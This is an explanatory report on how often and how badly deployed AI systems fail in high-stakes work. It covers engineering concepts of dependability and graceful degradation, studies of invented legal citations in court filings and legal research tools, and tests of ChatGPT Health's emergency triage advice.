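# How deployed AI systems fail in high-stakes work: how often, how badly, and whether they fail gracefully

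## What counts as failure, and what it means to fail gracefully

AI systems now do work in which a mistake can lose a lawsuit or injure a patient. Lawyers use them to draft court filings, doctors to write medical notes, and forecasters to help predict hurricanes. Taxi companies let them drive, and software engineers give them access to live databases. All of these systems fail sometimes, as do the people they assist or replace. Whether anyone should rely on them depends on how often they fail, how much harm follows, and whether anybody gets a warning. Most of the useful vocabulary for these questions comes from engineers, who have worked on them for decades, mostly for aircraft, nuclear reactors and ordinary software.

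### When an error counts

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. Service is correct when it does what the system is for, which may differ from what the written specification requires. A system can meet its full specification and still fail its users, who may recognize the failure only from its consequences. The paper concedes that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable."

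Failure is harder to define for AI systems because nobody writes a full specification for a task like "summarize this letter." A practical approach is to judge errors by their consequences. A substantive failure is an error that could change a decision or cause harm if nobody corrected it, as opposed to a flaw of style or format.

Suppose a system summarizes a letter and gives a date as March 14 instead of March 4. The error doesn't matter if it's an old family letter. But if the letter comes from a court and the date is the last day to appeal, a lawyer who trusts the summary may file ten days late and lose the client's case. No one can judge how serious the error is from the output alone, because it is the same in both cases.

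Severity is how much harm a failure does, or could do if it goes uncorrected. Avižienis and colleagues measure it against the benefit of the service. The harm from a minor failure is about as large as the benefit of correct service, while the harm from a catastrophic one is orders of magnitude larger. By this measure the wrong court date is close to catastrophic, even though nobody dies, because the harm is so large compared with the perhaps five minutes the summary saved the lawyer.

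Two kinds of substantive failure are very common in AI systems that produce text. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is inventing content and presenting it as fact. Omission is leaving out something necessary, and it can be harder to catch because the reader has to know what should be there.

### From counts to rates

A failure rate is the number of substantive failures divided by a stated number of uses, so it depends on what counts as one use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that failures per hour suit a system that continuously controls something dangerous, while probability of failure per demand suits a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when called on. They suggest a rate per flight for flight controls, because the danger is concentrated at takeoff and landing. For AI systems, the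 natural unit might be an answer, a medical note, a mile or a completed task.

The same tool can seem much more or less reliable depending on the unit used to count failures. Suppose each citation in a legal brief has a 1% chance of being fabricated, independently of the rest. A brief with 20 citations then has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of containing at least one fabrication. The judge who receives the brief has reason to care about the 18%. Butler and Finelli make the same conversion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a flight computer that processes ten inputs a second. For the chance of failure over a ten-hour mission to be one in a billion, the chance per input has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

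Incident registers can establish that a kind of failure happens and how bad it can get, but not how often it happens. If a register lists 500 failures of a tool, the tool may have failed once in twenty uses or once in a million. The list also includes only failures that somebody noticed, traced to the tool and reported. A longer list next year could mean more failures, more users or more press coverage. Drug safety has the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to classify how common a side effect is.

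Testing a system on a fixed set of cases gives a failure rate, but that rate may differ from the one in actual use. A system that fails on 2% of routine cases and 30% of hard ones would fail 16% of the time on a test where half the cases are hard, but only 3.4% of the time in an office where one case in twenty is hard. A test with too few hard cases would understate the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini write that test results predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of what users will feed in. They add that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew, as of 1993, how to convert a result from one environment to another.

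### What a clean record proves

When a test turns up no failures, the true failure rate is still unlikely to be zero, but a simple formula gives an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a limit close to 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for samples larger than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

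If an AI tool completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A hospital that uses such a tool to write 1,000 notes a day could be filing ten bad ones daily. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent and someone is able to spot a failure. 300 rewordings of the same ten questions are closer to ten trials than to 300. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives guidance on medical evidence, advises readers who see a claim of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. The rule also gives an upper limit rather than a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use the limit in later decisions,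 believing this is cautious, may make worse decisions. The estimate should also take into account other knowledge about the system.

Even when testing finds failures, the failure rate remains uncertain. Three failures in 300 trials give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%.

### Three meanings of "graceful"

A failure rate is an average, so it doesn't show how a system behaves as conditions get worse. Engineers call it "graceful degradation" when a system copes well, but they use the phrase to mean at least three different things.

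One meaning of failing gracefully is that performance declines in proportion to difficulty. The dictionary entry *fail-soft* applies "graceful degradation" to a computer system that keeps providing a reduced level of service after a fault. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) made this precise with an ordered family of specifications, in which a program has to satisfy a less restrictive specification as fewer of the assumed constraints hold. The opposite is abrupt failure, a sudden and large loss of performance or harm after a small change in conditions.

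Another meaning concerns warning. The computer scientist Jim Gray, whom the blog post *Background on “fail fast”* (2024) quotes, wanted software modules to be "fail-fast": a module should either work correctly or detect its fault, signal it and stop. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signaled failures from unsignaled ones, and note that the detector can itself go wrong in two ways, by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm. An unsignaled failure that looks like a normal result, so that nothing prompts a check, is a silent failure. (Avižienis and colleagues reserve "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which is nearly the reverse.)

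The last sense of degrading gracefully is that harm stays bounded when the system fails. *Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* defines a construction as degrading gracefully if, when too many of its components fail, it can fail only in the way they do, not in a worse way. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, as scanned prescriptions get blurrier, the accuracy of software that reads doses from them might decline proportionately, from 99% to 95% to 85%, while the screen displays every dose the same way, with no warning. Another product might read accurately up to a certain level of blur and reject any scan blurrier than that. Its service stops abruptly, but the pharmacist knows it has stopped. With either product, a rule that blocks any dose above the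 safe maximum would limit overdoses, whatever the accuracy, but it wouldn't catch doses that are too low. The product that rejects blurry scans could still cause harm in a night pharmacy where nobody is on duty to read them.

That last situation concerns fallback, which is what happens when the system stops or declines: a safe stop, a simpler method, or a person taking over. Spacecraft before NASA's Space Shuttle carried simple backup systems with severely reduced performance. According to *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, a weaker backup would not do for the Shuttle, because entry and landing demanded as much of the onboard systems as any other phase. Aborting a mission after every single failure would also have cost too much. NASA therefore required the Shuttle to be "fail operational/fail safe," meaning it could carry on with its mission after one failure and return safely after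 a second.

Software does not necessarily degrade gradually. A beam that holds ten tons will hold nine, and an engineer can test it at twelve for a margin. Littlewood and Strigini argue that digital systems lack this continuity because their failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Whether modern AI systems behave more like the beam or the software of 1993 has to be determined case by case.

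*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents, which take actions through software tools over many steps. It uses twelve metrics to assess whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, holds up under changed conditions, gives confidence figures that track its success, and keeps harm within bounds. It leaves harm out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in an average.

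### What aviation asks for

Aviation has gone furthest in tying permitted failure rates to severity. In the early years regulators checked aircraft systems against rules such as the fail-safe design concept, which tells designers to assume that any single part will fail and to make sure the airplane survives it. As aircraft acquired more safety-critical functions, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began, in 1982, to attach probabilities to failures as well. The current version of its guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets these ceilings:

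| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
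| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a simple calculation. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from about four accidents per 10 million flight hours caused by aircraft systems and lowers the target to one. It then divides that target among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, which gives one in a billion per flight hour for each condition. Littlewood and Strigini explain that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one-in-ten chance of experiencing a given catastrophic failure at least once.

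The FAA's guidance does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. A separate FAA rule covers latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. Designers must eliminate the significant ones as far as is practical, because a hidden fault can remain until a second failure combines with it to cause a disaster.

A manufacturer could not show by testing alone that it had met the strictest ceiling, because the rule of three would require 3 billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, and find that 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years, on average, to produce one failure. The case for safety therefore has to rely on design: backups, isolation between parts, warnings, and crew procedures. But backups help only if they do not fail together. Littlewood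 and Strigini cite experiments in which using separate versions of a program improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for another. Anyone who plans to check one AI model's answers with a second model should expect the same problem until tests show otherwise.

### Confidence and when to decline

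A system can warn its user or hand over at the right moment only if something in its output tracks how likely it is to be wrong. Some AI systems attach a confidence figure to each answer. These figures can have either of two useful properties without the other. Calibration means that the figures match actual success rates, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

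Suppose three systems each answer ten questions, and each gets eight right.

- System A attaches 80% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and its figures are no help in finding the two errors.
- System B attaches 99% to each right answer and 90% to each wrong one. Its average confidence is about 97% against a success rate of 80%, so it is badly overconfident, but its ranking is perfect.
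- System C attaches 100% to six answers, all of them right, and 50% to the other four, of which two are right. It is well calibrated, and its ranking is useful though imperfect.

Now let each system abstain, that is, decline to answer, whenever its confidence is below 95%. System B answers eight questions and gets them all right. System C answers six, also all right, and passes four to a person, two of them needlessly. System A answers nothing. Lower its threshold to 80% and it answers everything, errors included; no setting separates the good answers from the bad. System B's overconfidence is the easier defect to live with, because a user who keeps score can learn that "90%" from this system means trouble. (Ten answers are enough to illustrate the ideas, but far too few to measure either property.)

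A system that abstains more often can become more reliable but less available, as Gray defined those terms. He defined reliability as "not doing the wrong thing" and availability as "doing the right thing within the specified response time." Somebody else has to do the work the system turns down.

### Questions for each case

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so anyone who calls a system dependable has to state what the claim covers. For an AI system in professional use, that means answering five questions.

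1. How often does it fail? The answer needs a count of substantive failures, a stated number of uses, and some account of whether those uses resemble real work.
2. How severe are the failures, both typically and at worst? A rate that is tolerable for small errors may be intolerable for large ones, which is why decisions about reliance weigh probability and harm together.
3. What shape does the decline take? Performance may fall gradually as cases get harder or conditions get worse, or it may collapse.
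4. Who notices? The system may give a warning, or a person may catch the error, although people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking (automation bias).
5. What is the fallback, and is it ready in time to prevent the harm?

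## Invented citations in court filings and legal research tools

In the United States, England and other common-law countries, courts decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, so a lawyer's written argument has to cite them. A citation such as "995 F.2d 348" gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page where a decision begins, so anyone with access to the reports can look it up. Invented citations are easier to define than most AI failures because a cited case either exists or doesn't.

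The problem became widely known in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

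### How a language model invents a case

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. Unless it is connected to a database of cases, it relies on what it retained from its training text. That is usually enough for a landmark such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, but the model may have retained almost nothing about an obscure appeal. It can still produce a plausible name, court, volume and year because citations follow a regular format, and its training has tended to reward guessing over giving no answer.

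Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models, each once the default for free users, and checked the more than 8,000 citations that came back. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed or if the name didn't match the volume and page. For example, one document cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348," but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The fabrication rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, the oldest tested. It fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the newest tested, which was released in late 2025.

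If we again assume that fabrications are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fabrication at a rate of 1.23%, and a 74% chance at 6.57%. Fabrications probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both chances. But Liu and colleagues did not count real cases that a model misdescribed, so the share of briefs with some kind of citation error could be higher.

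Models seem to have more trouble with case law than with statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator marked 66.9% of the references to precedents in models' answers as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the references to statutes. The models did better when the prompt included the text of the law.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

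Legal research companies have built products on the same principle. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the language model with the user's question. The model can then copy the year of an obscure decision from the record instead of relying on its training data, so fabricated cases should become rare. By 2024 LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." That promise covered only the citations, and a real decision may not support what the answer says.

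Retrieval also depends on a clean database. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as an exhibit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main research platforms, both imported the fake opinion's full text and turned its citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases. The companies removed the text within a few days.

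In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested the companies' claims for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which a law journal published in 2025. They wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the evaluation, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The team scored every answer by hand. Another scorer independently labeled a sample of 48 and agreed with the original labels 85% of the time.

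An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it, so the category is much broader than fabrication. Refusals and correct answers that cited no source counted as incomplete.

| Tool, as of spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
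| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were wrong or misattributed. Its error rate across all questions was still about as low as Lexis+ AI's, because it gave no complete answer to most of them. Magesh and colleagues attribute the incomplete answers to a small database, which held only in-house articles on legal practice. The tool abstained because it lacked documents rather than because an answer was likely to be wrong, so its abstentions did little to screen out errors.

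Some of the errors were elementary. Westlaw's tool described a US Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, as holding the opposite of what it held. Another answer described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. Elsewhere the tool presented one party's argument as the court's ruling. Magesh and colleagues considered such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader can find them only by reading and understanding the source.

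The 17% and 33% come from deliberately hard questions, so they are not failure rates for everyday legal research, even in 2024. Magesh and colleagues say they were testing whether RAG had solved the problem, not estimating how often lawyers run into it. Some of the errors would not have harmed a lawyer who only wanted a starting point. The products have also changed since the test; LexisNexis released a second version of its tool within weeks.

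### Tests since 2024

The most useful comparison with lawyers is *VLAIR*, a July 2025 study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any research tool that didn't use generative AI. Accuracy made up half of each score, and citation quality and clarity made up the rest. Mondaq reports average scores of 74% to 78% for the AI products and 69% for the lawyers. But on the more complex questions, the lawyers scored nine points higher on average, according to Legal Cheek.

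Those scores grade the quality of answers and don't show how often a product fails. A product could earn 78% by giving many slightly weak answers or by giving mostly excellent ones and a few disastrous ones, and a client would much prefer the former. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the biggest vendors were also missing.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools on a narrower task, surveying state laws on unemployment insurance, and compared the results with surveys that government attorneys had compiled. Westlaw's tool was accurate 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, both worse than a standard RAG system. In some failures, the tool never retrieved the relevant provision. A lawyer who reads such a survey to avoid searching every state's code would struggle to notice the omission.

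*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested eight systems. The most reliable used GPT-5, and those built on a small open model, Llama 3 8B, hallucinated in nearly half of their answers. Most of the hallucinations were single unsupported claims in otherwise sound answers, so a lawyer who checked only some of the claims in an answer could easily miss the unsupported one.

### What the court database counts

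Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often AI hallucinations were reaching courts. A decision qualifies if the court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material an AI system had made up. The material is usually a fake case, but it can also be a false quotation, a misdescribed ruling or an invented exhibit. An accusation from the opposing party isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. In many entries, the only recorded consequence is a warning.

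The database held 712 cases in December 2025 (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 1,455 on May 17, 2026. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives a count of 2,334 in late November. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, gives 11 US entries for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025, and 668 for 2026 by late July.

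More recently, the number of cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth through late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues concluded in June that the problem was still growing and would not correct itself, but they wrote before most of the decline and tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The counts for the latest quarters may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Errors may also be getting harder to spot rather than rarer. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

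People representing themselves account for about 60% of the US entries and lawyers for about 40%, according to UNC Law Library. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Firms of more than 1,000 lawyers appeared twice. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases, of which 18 involved ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's AI products and three involved Lexis's. These figures don't show whether small firms are more careless or which tool is worst, because we don't know how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files.

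Lawyers can pick up a fake case from an internet search, without opening a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

The penalties vary widely. Of the 524 US cases from 2025, Langham counts 97 that led to monetary sanctions and 59 that led to disciplinary referrals. Of the 668 from the first seven months of 2026, 58 led to monetary sanctions and 21 to referrals, though more may follow. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that analyzed the database file in October, puts the median amount for US lawyers who had to pay at $3,000 and the highest at $110,204, in an Oregon case. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the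 Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months. Litigants can also be harmed. In 2023 a Maine court dismissed the complaint of someone who had cited two invented cases without a lawyer's help, and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees.

None of this gives a failure rate. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered," and no published study appears to have estimated what share of all court filings contain invented citations. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, comes closest. It divides the documented US cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that this is a minimum, because it includes only fabrications that somebody caught. It is also the wrong rate for deciding whether to trust an AI-drafted brief, because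 the 40 million cases include those in which nobody used AI.

Researchers have shown in scientific publishing that a proper audit of citations is possible. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Court filings would be harder to audit because the US federal courts charge by the page for access to their records, and the free collections of court opinions have gaps.

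### One brief, from revision to sanction

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an error that got past a firm's precautions in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advancement of legal fees. The plaintiffs' lawyer used a generative AI tool to revise a brief. A model asked only to rewrite a paragraph, not to find law, can still change a quotation or overstate what a court decided.

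He then filed the brief without verifying its citations. He almost certainly knew the risk, because he led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy, and over 200 people there had received training, but neither led anyone to open the cited decisions before the brief was filed.

In January 2026 the opposing lawyers told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions, which no earlier check had caught. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used AI, and filed a corrected version. He had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place, so the opposing lawyers had to write to the court again. Brinsa reports that the court spared the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

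All the cited cases were real, so software that only checks whether a case exists would have found no problem with the brief. The failed correction is harder to excuse than the original error, since by then the lawyer knew where to look. Others have done the same or worse. According to Vaquill AI, the court in the Oregon case with the $110,204 total found that deleting the fake cases but keeping the statements of law they had supported was not a correction, and called it a coverup. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which opposing counsel spotted six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The reply brief included an admission of "a serious error" but cited more fictitious cases, and the appeal papers ended up with 23 fake citations.

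### Cheap to check, but often unchecked

An invented citation is a silent failure because it looks just like a real one. As legal questions get harder, the share of citations that are invented can change gradually, but each citation is still either real or invented. A lawyer who checks ten citations and finds them all real has learned something about that share, but still can't be certain that the eleventh is real.

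Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes at most, and Hicks (2026) describes free tools for this in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Checking that the case says what the brief claims takes longer, because someone has to read it. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a database search won't catch a real case cited for the wrong proposition, and a quick skim may also miss the error if the case concerns a related area of law.

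AI can do some of that reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some misstatements of law that models had produced on their own, and tested whether AI agents could find them. An agent built on GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, including 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong page references. Only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors. Half of the brief excerpts contained a planted error. In ordinary briefs, where errors are presumably rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

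Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database the agents searched, which had no record of 132 genuine citations in the test. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged 25% of these, and one using Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. People without lawyers also can't easily tell a fake case from one that the free sites lack, because they rarely have a Westlaw or Lexis subscription.

Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's rules in May 2026 to require that filings include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. California's state bar has proposed a similar duty for lawyers, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Some US courts instead require a label on any document that involved AI. In heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*, one lawyer objects that standard law firm software now includes AI, so almost every document would need the label.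 A judge also couldn't tell from the label which citations to look up.

Judges are also putting pressure on opposing lawyers, who are best placed to catch fake citations. ABA Journal reports that over the year to July 2026, courts admonished lawyers for failing to notice or report fake citations in their opponents' filings. In at least two cases, judges refused to award legal fees or grant other relief to lawyers who had not pointed out the errors.

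## ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

Someone who asks a chatbot whether their wheezing can wait until Monday usually has nobody to check the answer, whereas the opposing lawyer and the judge can still catch an invented citation in a court filing. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is sending a patient to less urgent care than they need, and over-triage is sending them to more urgent care than they need.

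OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for health questions on January 7, 2026, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. By the end of February, researchers had reported that it recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies. Two other teams have since reused the test cases, and their results show how much that figure depends on the way the question is asked and the answers are counted.

### The original test

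Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing two days after the launch and published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 patient scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, while the other added measurements such as blood pressure and lab results. Three doctors independently judged the urgency of the resulting 60 vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient) on a four-letter scale:

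- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: make a doctor's appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: get to a doctor within one or two days
- D: leave for the emergency room immediately

The doctors settled on a single right answer for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighboring levels for the other half, such as C or D for a suspected blood clot in the leg.

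The team then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This produced 16 variants of each vignette, for a total of 960 prompts. Every prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose exactly one letter and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

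On the vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health was correct 93% of the time for patients who could wait weeks and 77% of the time for those who needed a doctor within two days. It did much worse at the extremes, getting 35% right for patients who could stay at home and 48% right for emergencies. When a patient could have stayed at home and the prompt included no measurements, it recommended a doctor 95% of the time. With measurements, that fell to 34%. In every emergency it got wrong, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

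ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was almost no help in spotting its wrong answers. According to the replies to the paper's reviewers, it averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared among answers to the same vignette.

A relative who played down the symptoms made a difference only in the borderline cases. In these cases, the recommendation departed from its baseline in 8 of 240 responses without the relative's comment and 32 of 240 with it. The abstract reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, which makes the effect seem larger than the counts do. It also says most of the changes were toward less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40. Many of the changes were from one acceptable answer to another, since the doctors had accepted two levels of urgency for each of these patients. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect,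 but the test was too small to rule out effects that would matter to patients.

The team also tested whether ChatGPT would display its banner directing people to a suicide crisis line. They ran 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts in 16 variants each, and the banner appeared at least once for only four of the vignettes. For one patient who had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 variants when the prompt gave only symptoms and in none when the prompt also included normal lab results. This is an abrupt failure, because normal lab results have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line.

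### Two illnesses, four vignettes

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, which came from 16 variants of each of four vignettes. Only these four vignettes had D as their single right answer, and they described just two patients, each in two versions.

One patient was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The version of the case with measurements included slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which can mean that a patient is beginning to tire and breathe too little. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health often mentioned such warning signs, then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within two days.

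The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. It can be fatal without treatment. ChatGPT Health usually recommended the emergency room, but in five responses it did not, even though it described the condition as probable early or mild ketoacidosis in its explanations.

After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four more, all with textbook symptoms: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in every case. The paper's supplement gives the counts for each illness, which can be used to calculate several quite different failure rates.

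| Emergencies counted | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma only | 28 of 32 | 88% |
| Ketoacidosis only | 5 of 32 | 16% |
| Asthma and ketoacidosis (the published figure) | 33 of 64 | 52% |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 128 | 0% |
| All six | 33 of 192 | 17% |

None of these figures is the rate at which ChatGPT Health missed real emergencies. Estimating that would require knowing which emergencies people bring to it, and in what proportions. The 64 responses are also far from independent. The same reviewer observed that if changing the patient's race or sex hardly affects the output, the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times."

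Little of this reached the public. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), did say that the tool handled textbook emergencies well. But it reported that the tool failed in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care without mentioning that this rate was based on only four vignettes. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot didn't tell patients with ketoacidosis to go to the hospital, when in fact it told them to go in 27 of 32 responses.

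Girish Nadkarni, the paper's senior author, gave a more careful account in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). He said the tool got textbook emergencies right but had trouble when there was an "element of time," meaning someone had to judge how long the patient could safely wait. The results fit that account, though two illnesses are weak evidence of a pattern.

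### One letter or a paragraph

People don't normally ask a chatbot to answer with a letter and forbid it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much those rules affected the results. ChatGPT Health wasn't available to them in Australia, so they used general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their findings are therefore more about the test than about ChatGPT Health.

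The researchers began with 17 scenarios of their own, including an asthma emergency. They gave each of five models the same description of the asthma patient 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times with a free-text answer. When answering in free text, all five models recommended emergency care every time. When forced to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of the 25 trials, GPT-5.2 in 4, Gemini 3 Flash in 6, and the two Claude models in all 25.

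An early version of the paper relied on this set of scenarios alone, and its title attributed the failures to "evaluation format, not model capability." The team then did a much closer replication, with less clear-cut results. They had an AI model rewrite the baseline variant of all 60 original vignettes as messages that a patient might send, with the same facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. They then tested six models in four formats.

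| Format | Answers in the acceptable range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the free-text answers were slightly worse overall and much worse on the emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore dropped the general claim that natural conversation fixes the models' failures, and the title now includes the phrase "not only model capability."

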